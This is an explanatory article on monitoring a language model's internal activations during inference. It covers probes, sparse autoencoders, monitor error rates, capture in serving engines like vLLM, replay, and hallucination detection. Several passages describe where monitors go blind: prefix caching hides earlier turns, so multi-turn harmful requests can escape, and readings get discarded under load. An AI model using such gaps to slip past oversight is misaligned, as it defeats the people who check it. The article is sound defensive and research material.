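# Real-time monitoring of model activations and feature correlations during inference

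## Activations, features and probes

Real-time activation monitoring means reading the numbers inside a language model while it answers a request, in order to detect things like a request for help with a cyberattack or personal data leaking into a reply. Ordinary content moderation instead uses a second program, often a large model itself, to inspect the text going in or coming out. Getting the internal numbers takes almost no extra computation, because the monitored model already computes them to produce its next word. Engineers also use them to find faults in a model, partly by tracking which internal signals tend to occur together.

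### One token through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token's embedding, a fixed list of d numbers. For example, d is 2,560 in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google that Mallagundla and Patel monitored in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026).

Take the token "bank" in "the river bank". Its embedding is the same whether the text concerns rivers or money. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (34 in Gemma 3 4B), and each layer does two things to it. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, which is how "river" comes to affect "bank". A small network called an MLP then works on the result at that position alone. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each one adds its output to what is already there:

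h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. The activation that most monitors read is its value at one layer and one token, a vector h of d real numbers (h in R^d). After the last layer, the model multiplies h by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. Everything the later layers use for that prediction passes through the residual stream, so it is a natural place to monitor.

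Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t. A reading taken there never needs revising when more text arrives.

Running a trained model (inference) has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and produces the activations for all its tokens together. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, producing one new activation vector per layer at each step, while the attention steps reuse stored results from earlier tokens. A monitor therefore receives the vectors for the whole prompt together before the answer begins, then those for one token at a time.

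Mallagundla and Patel's monitor relies on the computation at each position being the same in prefill and generation. They trained detectors for seven business topics on finished, labelled conversations in prefill, then ran the same detectors unchanged while Gemma generated its own answers. With well-chosen inputs, the detectors assigned 90 to 98 percent of the tokens to a topic that the prompt had requested. Nobody had labelled those answers token by token, so the figure measures agreement with the prompt, not whether the detectors placed each change of topic correctly.

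### Linear probes

The simplest way to turn an activation into a score is a linear probe:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of d weights and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The sigmoid maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as an estimated probability that the label applies.

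Suppose a model has only three numbers per activation, and a probe for "this text is about cats" has w = (3, −1, 2) and b = −2. One token has the activation (0.8, 0, 0.35), which the blog Astral Codex Ten uses in its lay introduction to the field as the average activation over many contexts involving cats. The sum is 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.35 − 2 = 1.1, and sigmoid(1.1) is about 0.75. Another token has the activation (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). Its sum is 0.3 − 0.9 + 0.4 − 2 = −2.2, and sigmoid(−2.2) is about 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only the first token.

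A probe's weights come from labelled examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran harmful and harmless prompts through the model and saved the activations from one middle layer. They then adjusted their probes to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that is largest for confident wrong answers. This training changes only the probe. Once trained, a linear probe on Gemma 3 4B uses 2,560 multiplications per token, while the model itself performs billions.

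A probe's weights do not explain its outputs. Spanioli and David (2026) point out in *GATEWATCH* that individual entries of h rarely match any recognisable concept. An engineer therefore learns very little from a large weight on entry 1,907. A probe also covers only the label that someone collected examples for.

### Sparse autoencoders and their features

The entries of an activation vector are hard to interpret because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features share dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, starts with two features stored in a single number, a − b, where a and b are the features' strengths and both are usually zero. A positive value almost certainly means that a is active, and a negative value that b is. A decoder with a cut-off at zero therefore recovers both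 features almost perfectly when they are rare enough. A purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, because an increase in b changes its output in the same way as a decrease in a.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies a cut-off of this kind to the whole activation. It is a small network, separate from the language model, with two halves. The encoder computes

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

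where W_enc has one row for each of m features, and m is far larger than d. For Gemma 3 4B, the SAEs that Mallagundla and Patel used have 16,384 features per layer against the model's 2,560 dimensions. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per feature:

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec

The function σ decides which features count as active. Many recent SAEs use JumpReLU, which the pseudo-code in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) defines as returning the value z if it exceeds a threshold θ and zero otherwise. Each feature learns its own θ. If an SAE had a row with the same weights and bias as the cat probe above, and θ were 0.5, the first token's value of 1.1 would pass through unchanged, while a value of 0.3 would become 0. Earlier SAEs cut off at zero and added a penalty on the total strength of the features, which weakened the strong ones along with the noise. JumpReLU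 separates detecting which features are present from estimating how strong they are, two goals that Google DeepMind (2024) described as difficult to balance.

Arithmetically, a single SAE feature is a linear probe with a cut-off, computed with one row of the encoder, one bias and one threshold. Unlike a probe, an SAE learns its weights from unlabelled text.

Few features fire on any one token because the training makes each active feature pay for itself. The quantity to minimise is

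‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

so a feature earns its place on a token only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than λ. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for Google's open collection of SAEs, used a variant of this penalty that pulls the count towards a target, between 10 and 150 active features out of dictionaries of 16 thousand to one million. At Alibaba, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, aimed for averages of 80 or 160 active features out of 16 or 65 thousand, which is roughly 0.1 to 1 percent. The count varies from token to token, since JumpReLU imposes no quota.

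Training produces features that have numbers but no names. To name a feature, McDougall and colleagues show a language model some passages on which the feature fires and some on which it does not, and ask for an explanation. They then give the model that explanation with a shuffled list of passages and check whether it can pick out the ones that activate the feature. Features that fire rarely tend to score better. The name is a hypothesis based on examples, and it can be wrong for other text. Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might also fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on passages with no logical connection.

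There is some reason to doubt SAE evaluation scores. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. They also say that a feature may fit its description well and still play no part in what the network does, which matters for debugging. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality.

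The features also do not add up to the whole activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the remainder, h − ĥ, nicknamed "dark matter", in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, which suggests that the error includes structure the SAE missed and is not just random noise. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly. In the middle layers, the part of the error that no linear function could predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues still listed how much SAEs miss, and how much that matters in practice, among the open problems.

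Unlike a monitor that reads only features, a probe on h can use this remainder, but researchers disagree about whether raw activations are the better input overall.

### Measuring a monitor's errors

Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 responses, 100 of which are the kind it is meant to catch. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
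| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. Some papers instead give the false-negative rate, the share it misses, which here is 10 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 out of 288, or about 31 percent.

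More than two thirds of this monitor's alerts are false, even though it detects 90 percent of bad responses and flags only 2 percent of harmless ones. Precision also depends on how common bad responses are. If only 10 of the 10,000 responses were bad, the same monitor would catch 9 of them and flag about 200 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to about 4 percent.

All three numbers depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, the monitor catches more bad cases but also raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted mix of the two error rates on separate validation data, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over harmless material.

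Researchers often use AUROC to compare monitors without fixing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold varies, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Mallagundla and Patel tested whether their detectors became less confident on jokes and small talk inserted into a response. One detector's AUROC was only 0.54 and 0.51 on the two sizes of Gemma, so its confidence was almost useless for spotting the insertions.

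A high AUROC can be misleading. Suppose 5 percent of harmless cases score above every bad case and the other 95 percent score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below 5 percent misses every bad case. An operator with millions of harmless requests a day needs to know the detection rate at a very low false-positive rate, which AUROC does not measure.

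### From diagnostic to monitor

Probes began as a way to study networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers, which measure something without influencing it. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 94 percent after the first block to 31 percent after the last. Even the random layers of an untrained network reduced a probe's error from 8 to 2 percent on a simple task of recognising handwritten digits. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, so Shi and colleagues place it near the lower end of their scale of evidence about a feature. From about 2023, researchers turned probes into safety monitors for targets such as deception and jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat a model's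 safeguards). By late 2025 the Japanese company Rakuten was reportedly using SAE-based probes in production to detect personal data, and in January 2026 Kramár and colleagues reported misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini.

A live monitor captures activations from chosen layers while the model runs, scores them with a probe or a set of features, and responds by writing to a log, alerting a person, running a check that uses more compute, or stopping the answer. Scoring can take as little as one dot product per token. Capture takes more engineering because serving software normally discards each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them.

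## Reading activations from a model as it runs

To read an activation, an engineer adds a step to the forward pass, the model's run through all its layers for one batch of tokens. The step copies the activation vector, or computes a score from it, before the server reuses the memory holding the vector. This can take only a few lines of code. Doing it without slowing the service is harder, because serving software gets much of its speed from shortcuts that leave no place to insert extra code or that skip part of the computation.

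### Hooks and added operations

Programmers usually read activations with a hook, a function they attach to one part of a model. PyTorch, the software library behind most open models, calls the hook whenever that part finishes running. With a probe on layer 20, for example, the GPU (the processor that runs the model) computes the layer's output vectors for every token in the batch, and PyTorch passes them to the hook. The hook copies the vectors or multiplies them by the probe's weights, and layer 21 then receives the vectors unchanged.

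Hooks work well in research but badly in a live service. A hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, the server's ordinary processor. In eager mode, the simplest way to run a model, the CPU launches the GPU's operations one at a time, so PyTorch can call a hook between two of them. But generating a single token involves many small operations, and launching them takes a noticeable share of the time. Serving software therefore records the whole sequence of operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replays the recording for each new token. No Python runs during a replay, so hooks don't fire, and an operator who wants to use ordinary hooks has to turn CUDA graphs off.

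Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland avoided this in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* by making the capture one more GPU operation inside the graph. When the replay reaches that operation, the GPU copies the vector into a ring buffer, a fixed area of GPU memory that the program overwrites from the start once it is full. The GPU also writes a 64-byte note of where the copy is, and the model moves straight on to its next operation. Meanwhile, a separate CPU thread looks for new notes, moves the copies into ordinary memory in batches, labels each with its request and token positions, and writes them to a database.

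The DMI-Lib software slowed batch jobs by 0.4 to 6.8 percent in tests with seven capture points in every layer of three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, compared with 34 to 60 percent for PyTorch hooks. Without its ring buffer, DMI-Lib fell back on Python callbacks, and its overhead for a decode step on a small Qwen model rose from 5 to 64 percent. About 95 percent of that overhead was slower computation, and the rest was time spent moving data. Most of the overhead of a naive hook therefore comes from losing the CUDA graph.

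These are the developers' measurements of their own software, but IBM's engineers have since made the same change to their add-on for capturing activations in vLLM, a widely used open program for serving models. Yu and colleagues had found that the first token took 152 to 252 milliseconds with an early version of the add-on, even at one request per second, compared with 12 to 34 milliseconds for plain vLLM. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that builds the capture into the CUDA graphs by default and runs ordinary hooks only in eager mode.

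Capture can also change the model's output slightly. Compilers merge neighbouring operations and keep the intermediate results at high precision, but a capture point in the middle forces the GPU to write those results to memory at the model's usual 16 bits. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, Yu and colleagues found that output was bit-for-bit identical for most capture points but differed slightly when they captured attention's query and key vectors. They could not capture the attention scores, because fast attention code never writes the full table of scores to memory.

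### What a serving engine complicates

A serving engine is the program that runs one model for many users at once. vLLM and SGLang are two leading open ones. To keep the GPU busy, the engine processes tokens from many requests together. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes in its blog post *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* how the engine lays these tokens end to end in a single array. If three prompts of 5, 40 and 300 tokens arrive together, a hook receives 345 vectors, and vectors 6 to 45 belong to the second prompt. The engine may also cut a long prompt into chunks and process them in separate passes, so the first vector in a pass could belong to the 2,049th token of its prompt. The capture code has to look up each vector's request and position in the engine's records, and a mistake could attach one customer's score to another customer's conversation.

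Activations are harder to read when a model is too large to fit on one GPU. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix and computes a partial result, and the GPUs add their partial results together at fixed points in each layer. A hook placed before one of these points reads an incomplete vector. Every GPU has the same complete vector afterward, so a hook placed there only needs to read from one GPU. Goodfire captured activations after such a point, just after the layer adds its MLP output to the residual stream. Yu and colleagues instead had each GPU record and tag what it held, then joined the pieces later, with an overhead of 1.7 to 3.3 percent on a model split over as many as four GPUs. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) also captures activations inside the split forward pass, for models of up to 70 billion parameters,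 without collecting the weights or activations in one place. A linear probe can be split too, because a GPU that holds part of h can compute its own part of w·h, and the parts add up to the full score.

Prefix caching is a more serious problem for a monitor, since some of a request's activations are never computed. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to the model or the earlier turns of a conversation. For each earlier token, the attention steps need only a key vector and a value vector per layer, which the engine stores in a KV cache. When a new request starts with text already in the cache, the engine reuses these vectors and skips the forward pass for those tokens. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and many other providers use the technique.

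The prefix cache holds no residual-stream vectors, and the engine does not recompute them for cached tokens. In a developer's report on a sister project, vLLM's *Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O* (2026), the engine returned 57 token vectors for a prompt with prefix caching off and 25 for the same prompt with it on. A monitor on that server would have missed more than half of the prompt when caching was on. In a long conversation, it might receive only the newest message, so it could miss a harmful request that a user has spread over several turns.

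One remedy is to store the activations as well. *Hidden states*, from the documentation for the caching tool LMCache, describes a store that keeps activations under the same keys as the KV cache and returns them only up to the first gap in either store. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching in Omni Models* describes a similar store in CPU memory, which joins the saved vectors to the newly computed ones. A monitor with a fixed probe could save just the probe's score, a single number, instead of the activations. The engine reuses cached text only when everything before it also matches, so the saved score remains valid until someone changes the probe.

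Speculative decoding causes the opposite problem, which is too many activations. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those it agrees with. Schmitt-Ulms writes in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that this speeds up generation by up to two to five times. The large model computes activations for the rejected guesses too, so a monitor that reads these activations could raise an alarm over text that no user received. *Speculative Probing* (2026) avoids this by reading only accepted tokens. It reuses keys and values the drafting component already computed and discards its own working data afterwards, so drafting continues as before.

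### Three designs and what they cost

A monitor can score each activation vector in place and keep only the score, compute a few selected SAE features, or export the full vectors for another program to analyze. The table shows the resource requirements for Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers and d = 3,584, assuming 2 bytes per number.

| Design | Monitor's weights on the GPU | Multiplications per token | Output per token |
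|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 3,584 × 2 bytes ≈ 7 KB | 3,584 | One number |
| Four selected SAE features | 4 × 7 KB ≈ 29 KB | 4 × 3,584 = 14,336 | Four yes/no values |
| All 16,384 SAE features, one layer | 58.7 million × 2 bytes ≈ 117 MB | 16,384 × 3,584 ≈ 58.7 million | The active features |
| All SAE features, 42 layers | 42 × 117 MB ≈ 4.9 GB | About 2.5 billion | The active features |
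| Full vectors, 42 layers | None | None | 42 × 3,584 × 2 bytes ≈ 301 KB |

**Scoring in place** takes so little compute that the remaining overhead depends mostly on which running totals the monitor keeps. A monitor that reads all 42 layers and averages the vectors over the whole prompt before scoring them needs 42 × 3,584 running totals for each request, or 588 KiB at 4 bytes each. If it scores each token first and averages the scores, it needs one running total per probe. Both methods give the same result because the dot product of w with an average vector equals the average of the dot products. Spanioli and David compared the two approaches with 1,000 linear probes in vLLM. Storing every layer's vectors and averaging them reduced the server's throughput by 15 percent and its KV cache capacity by 24 percent. Scoring as each layer ran reduced throughput by 4 percent and cache capacity by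 less than 1 percent.

**Selected features** also take little compute, because a server can calculate one SAE feature without the other 16,383. Spanioli and David's GateWatch uses an average of 3.8 features per monitor, drawn from any layer. It computes each feature once, even if several monitors need it, and records whether the feature has fired rather than storing the vector. With 1,000 monitors running, the server kept 97 to 98 percent of its normal throughput. However, someone has to choose the features in advance, and the server has no record of any others if an investigator later needs them.

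Running the full encoders avoids that choice but uses a lot of memory. Gemma-2-9B's own weights take up about 18 GB at 2 bytes each, and encoders for all 42 layers add roughly a quarter to that, leaving less memory for the KV cache and so for simultaneous requests. When Spanioli and David loaded encoders of this size and read only the last token of each prompt, throughput fell to 80 percent of normal and KV cache capacity to 83 percent. Reading and pooling every token did not fit on their 80 GB GPU. Full encoding at one layer takes much less memory and is enough for a tool like the one in miLLM's *Probe Monitoring*, which shows the most active features in a browser.

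**Exporting full vectors** lets an engineer run new probes on them later. At 10,000 tokens a second, all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B produce about 3 GB a second, or 260 TB a day. A single layer produces about 6 TB a day. vLLM has included an export feature since version 0.18.0. Schmitt-Ulms explains that the vectors from even one request can be too large to send back in the ordinary reply, since 8,000 tokens from four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model come to 268 MB. The server instead writes a file and returns its location. To store the vectors, vLLM's developers added a fake draft model that makes no guesses and keeps the vectors in its own KV cache, which the engine can already manage. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* recommends the feature for training draft models, for distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) and for offline analysis. By default, the feature saves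 only the prompt's activations, and it does not work with chunked prompts.

If activations are captured faster than the connection from the GPU can carry them, the buffer eventually fills, and the server has to slow the model down or discard readings. In a test that only processed prompts, Yu and colleagues switched on all 325 capture points, including the very large attention tables, and the job took about seven to eight times as long as normal. A larger buffer only postponed the slowdown. In a similar overload, discarding the readings from some requests cut the overhead from 692 to 56 percent. That is acceptable for research, where a sample is enough, but a safety monitor that discards readings under heavy load leaves those requests unchecked. Capturing fewer layers, or scoring the activations on the GPU, avoids the problem.

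### Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking

The largest worked example of export comes from Goodfire, which modified SGLang to save the residual stream at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open model from Moonshot AI. Goodfire wanted the data to train an SAE. The GPU copies each batch of vectors into a reserved area of its own memory. A CPU thread then moves the copies off the GPU, and another thread sorts the mixed batches back into separate texts and writes them to disk.

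Goodfire reports collecting activations at 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines processed 3 billion tokens in six hours, which is consistent with that speed. The compressed activations took up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach would have taken close to a week on the same hardware.

This is the vendor's own account, and it does not give the server's speed without capture, so the 14,000 figure does not show how much capture slowed the server. The task was also easier than live monitoring because the engineers ran the model over finished texts, which needs only prefill. They left out CUDA graphs because those mainly help decode. SGLang now turns on graphs for prefill by default in supported configurations, so anyone repeating the work would have to deal with them there too. Goodfire says it also built a live demonstration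 on the same modified server, in which users turn features up or down while the model is reasoning.

### Holding back output or checking alongside it

An operator can run the monitor synchronously, so that the server holds back the next token or action until the score is ready. If the check is asynchronous, the model continues while the monitor works, and the server can stop only the output that follows a bad score. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B produced a token about every 7 milliseconds. At that speed, if an asynchronous alert arrives 200 milliseconds after the token that caused it, the user has already received nearly 30 more tokens.

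A linear probe is fast enough to check every token synchronously. The server already copies each chosen token to the CPU to send it out, and a 4-byte score adds almost nothing to that copy. The check has to be synchronous if the score is to influence the next token. For example, *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a monitor that, during generation, scores the user's intent, the safety of the response and the risk of hallucination, and proposes using these scores to constrain what the model writes next.

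Waiting for a probe's result is most valuable just before an irreversible action. Ko and colleagues include a probe for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a command line. Before each step, the probe reads the last token of the prompt and estimates the probability that the next action will follow a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. An asynchronous alert could arrive after the agent had already sent the email. The same add-on has a probe that estimates the risk of hallucination before the first word of an answer.

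Asynchronous checks suit slower monitors, logging and fault-finding. DMI-Lib's export is asynchronous, as is *Speculative Probing*, which works outside the main decoding path. An operator can also compromise by showing the text a few dozen tokens behind what the model has generated. This delays the start of the answer slightly, but gives a slower check time to finish before the user sees the passage being checked.

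### Who can take the readings

All of these methods require control of the server that runs the model. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model such as Gemma, Llama, Qwen or Kimi K2 on a server they control, but a closed model runs only on servers controlled by its developer or by a cloud company acting on the developer's behalf.

Customers of a closed API receive text, and sometimes token probabilities, but no activations. Customers who rent an open model from a hosting company usually don't get activations either, because the host decides what the server exports. In vLLM, for example, whoever starts the server chooses whether to extract activations and from which layers. If extraction is enabled, a customer can ask for it to include output tokens, but a customer cannot enable it. Customers without access to activations can run an open model over their transcripts and probe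 that model instead, but the readings describe how the open model processes the text, which may differ from how the model that wrote it did.

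## What live monitoring adds to offline analysis

Live monitoring lets an operator read activations while there is still time to stop the answer, and it can cover conversations that nobody will store or run again. If the conversation is saved, replaying it later recovers almost everything a live monitor would have read. The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so running the transcript through the same model produces nearly the same vectors. The value of live monitoring depends on how accurate the early readings are.

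### Replaying a conversation

To replay a conversation, an engineer feeds the saved tokens back to the model as one long prompt. Regenerating the answer would not work, because the model might produce a different word early on, and every later activation would then come from a different text. The engineer needs the saved tokens rather than just the text, because a word can often be split into tokens in more than one way. The replay also has to include the rest of the model's context, such as the operator's standing instructions, tool results and any reasoning hidden from the user.

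Even then, the numbers differ slightly because computers round. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use, can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s together first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258. GPUs usually keep running totals at higher precision than this, which makes the discrepancies much smaller. But prefill and decode can add up the same products in different orders, and the order can also change with the number of requests in a batch or the number of GPUs.

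Small differences between the original computation and the replay usually change a linear probe's score very little. They matter more where the computation has a cut-off. An SAE feature just above its threshold during the conversation could be just below it in the replay. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, a tiny change can occasionally send a token through different ones. Mallagundla and Patel, whose topic detectors depend on prefill and decode being equivalent, did not report how large the differences were.

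Rounding is a bigger problem when the model generates its answer again. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, a model from their employer Anthropic, for a random odd number, while its instructions hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. Small numerical details of the forward pass partly determined whether it gave an even number, and the behaviour did not seem reproducible through Anthropic's public service. Replaying saved tokens avoids this problem because the answer can no longer change.

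Sometimes an investigator cannot replay a conversation through the model. The operator may have deleted the text to comply with a privacy rule or a customer's contract. The developer may have updated or withdrawn the model, and even a compressed copy of the same model produces somewhat different activations. If the server steered the model by altering its activations, the replay has to make the same alterations at the same tokens. When a replay is impossible, the only readings left are those saved during the conversation. An operator can keep a probe's scores after deleting the conversation, but a score of 0.97 without the text gives an investigator very little to check.

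### Training on finished text

Because of this equivalence, developers can train a monitor entirely offline. Mallagundla and Patel's system, TopicScope, learned from conversations that GPT-5.6 Luna had written. There were 10,000 of them, with each topic's passage marked, and the researchers kept 1,500 aside for testing. They read 150 SAE features from each of the last ten layers of Gemma 3 1B and 4B, and trained small networks to label each token using only that token and earlier ones. With features chosen for how well they separated the topics, the detectors scored about 95 to 97 out of 100 on the test conversations. (This score, macro-F1, combines precision and detection rate for each topic and averages over the topics.)

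Most of the detectors transferred well to Gemma's own answers to 1,000 of the test prompts, but one did not. It was a small recurrent network that read the features of Gemma 3 4B that were most active overall, whether or not they separated the topics. On the prewritten conversations, it scored 5 points lower than the same network with features picked afresh for each token. On Gemma's own answers, it assigned 69 percent of tokens to a requested topic, 25 points below the other version's 94 percent.

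Replaying Gemma's answers in prefill would have revealed the same weakness, because it came from a change in the text, not in how the model processes it. For example, Gemma's answers were longer, at about 1,240 tokens compared with 820. A developer can therefore find this kind of fault before launch by testing the monitor on text from the model it will be used on.

Labels are harder to get in live monitoring than in offline analysis. Detectors using the most active features found every requested topic in 95 to 99 percent of the prewritten answers, but in only 34 to 69 percent of Gemma's answers. Mallagundla and Patel attribute most of the drop to Gemma, which tends to leave out topics when a prompt asks for several. However, better-chosen features raised one detector's figure from 34 to 81 percent, so that detector's own mistakes must also have caused much of its drop. Someone would have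 to label Gemma's answers to determine how much each cause contributed, and a live monitor has to work without such labels.

### Flagging invented facts during an answer

Invented names and citations are a good test of whether early readings help, because a reader may act on one before anyone checks it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag such inventions token by token. Five open models wrote long factual answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label each name, date and citation as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with only 84 percent of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers inserted errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling method found 81 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unaltered entities.

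The linear probes read a layer near the end of the model, and each entity receives the highest score of any of its tokens, which helps when only one token is wrong, such as the "02" in "born in 2002". The model computes a token's activation after choosing that token, so the probes can flag an error only after it is in the text, though perhaps before it reaches the user's screen.

Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with two measures of the model's uncertainty. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy requires several sampled answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. They also tried a stronger probe with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's weights. The table gives AUROC for two Llama models on long factual answers and short trivia answers.

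| Method | 8B, long | 8B, short | 70B, long | 70B, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The probes did much better than the uncertainty measures on long answers. At a false-positive rate of 10 percent, the linear probe caught 65 percent of the 70B model's invented entities in long answers, and the LoRA probe caught 72 percent. With that false-positive rate, an answer with 40 correct names and dates would get about four false flags.

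These error rates limit what an operator can do with the warning. Obeso and colleagues tried stopping the answer and replacing it with "I don't know" whenever any token's score passed a threshold. Without the monitor, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a factual test, and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. With the monitor, the remaining answers were more reliable, but reducing errors by a worthwhile amount also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers considered this impractical. Highlighting doubtful names instead would keep the correct answers, but the reader would still have to check those names.

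They also ran each model's LoRA probe on answers written by the other models, and AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from how a model reads the text rather than from information that only the writing model has. For this task, a different model reading the finished answer would do almost as well, so the main advantages of a live probe are speed and cost. The LoRA probe is also easier to use offline. Its adapters alter the model they are attached to, and training them to leave its answers unchanged slightly reduces accuracy. An engineer replaying the text can attach the adapters to a separate copy, so the live model is unaffected.

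### Before the first word

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found a much weaker case for probes. They asked seven models, ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions and compared probes with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities of the tokens it chose. The server already has those probabilities. Confidence was the better detector in all five models with 410 million parameters or more. For Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.75 compared with 0.67 for the probe, and for Pythia-6.9B it was 0.76 compared with 0.66. (The paper's introduction gives larger gaps than its table of results for these two models, but the direction is the same.)

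This conflicts less with Obeso and colleagues' results than it seems to. On short trivia answers, entropy also beat their linear probe for the 8B model, 0.94 to 0.92. Their probes did much better than entropy on long answers, where a model often has many good ways to continue a sentence, so a wide spread of probabilities need not mean that a fact is wrong. Obeso and colleagues also trained on thousands of labelled answers per model for their main results, while Roy and colleagues had only 500. An operator whose model gives short factual answers should probably try confidence first, since it needs no access to activations.

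Roy and colleagues argue that probes still have one use that confidence cannot serve. The activation at the last token of the prompt exists before the answer begins, so a probe there can warn that the model is likely to get the question wrong. In the four models with more than a billion parameters, this early reading had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.66, which is only slightly better than guessing. The evidence that early readings are better than later ones is weak. The reading before the first token was significantly better than the reading four tokens later, at the 5 percent level, in two of the seven models. Roy and colleagues report that one of these results survives a Holm-Bonferroni correction for running seven tests. But that method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007, and the smallest was 0.012, so neither result survives.

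The entropy of the model's probabilities for the first answer token can also provide a warning this early. The server has those probabilities by the end of prefill, so it can measure their entropy before sending anything. Roy and colleagues averaged confidence and entropy over the whole answer, so their results do not show whether the probe beats this simpler signal.

A weak early warning is still useful if a false alarm does little harm. Roy and colleagues suggest using the warning to trigger a search for relevant documents before the model answers. If the alarm is false, the search wastes a second or two, whereas a refusal would withhold a correct answer. The operator needs a fallback like this because shifting the activations along the probe's direction never corrected a wrong answer in any of the seven models.

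### Covering real traffic

Replaying a conversation repeats the model's whole computation, whereas a live probe adds almost nothing to the computation already running. Prefill makes the replay faster than the original conversation, but replaying every conversation would still take a lot of hardware, so in practice operators replay a sample.

Samples can also leave out whole groups of users. To compare safety tests with ordinary conversations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used internal coding sessions and conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. A live probe can score everyone's requests and save only the scores, so it is more practical for traffic the operator has promised not to keep.

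Live activation monitoring covers only the workloads where someone turns it on. OpenAI has acknowledged that its internal monitoring concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or use of a model with tools. Its expanded system begins with activation classifiers. Text-based monitoring can also cover everything if the operator pays for the compute. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes checking for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools, at "significant compute cost".

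### Slow methods and repeated experiments

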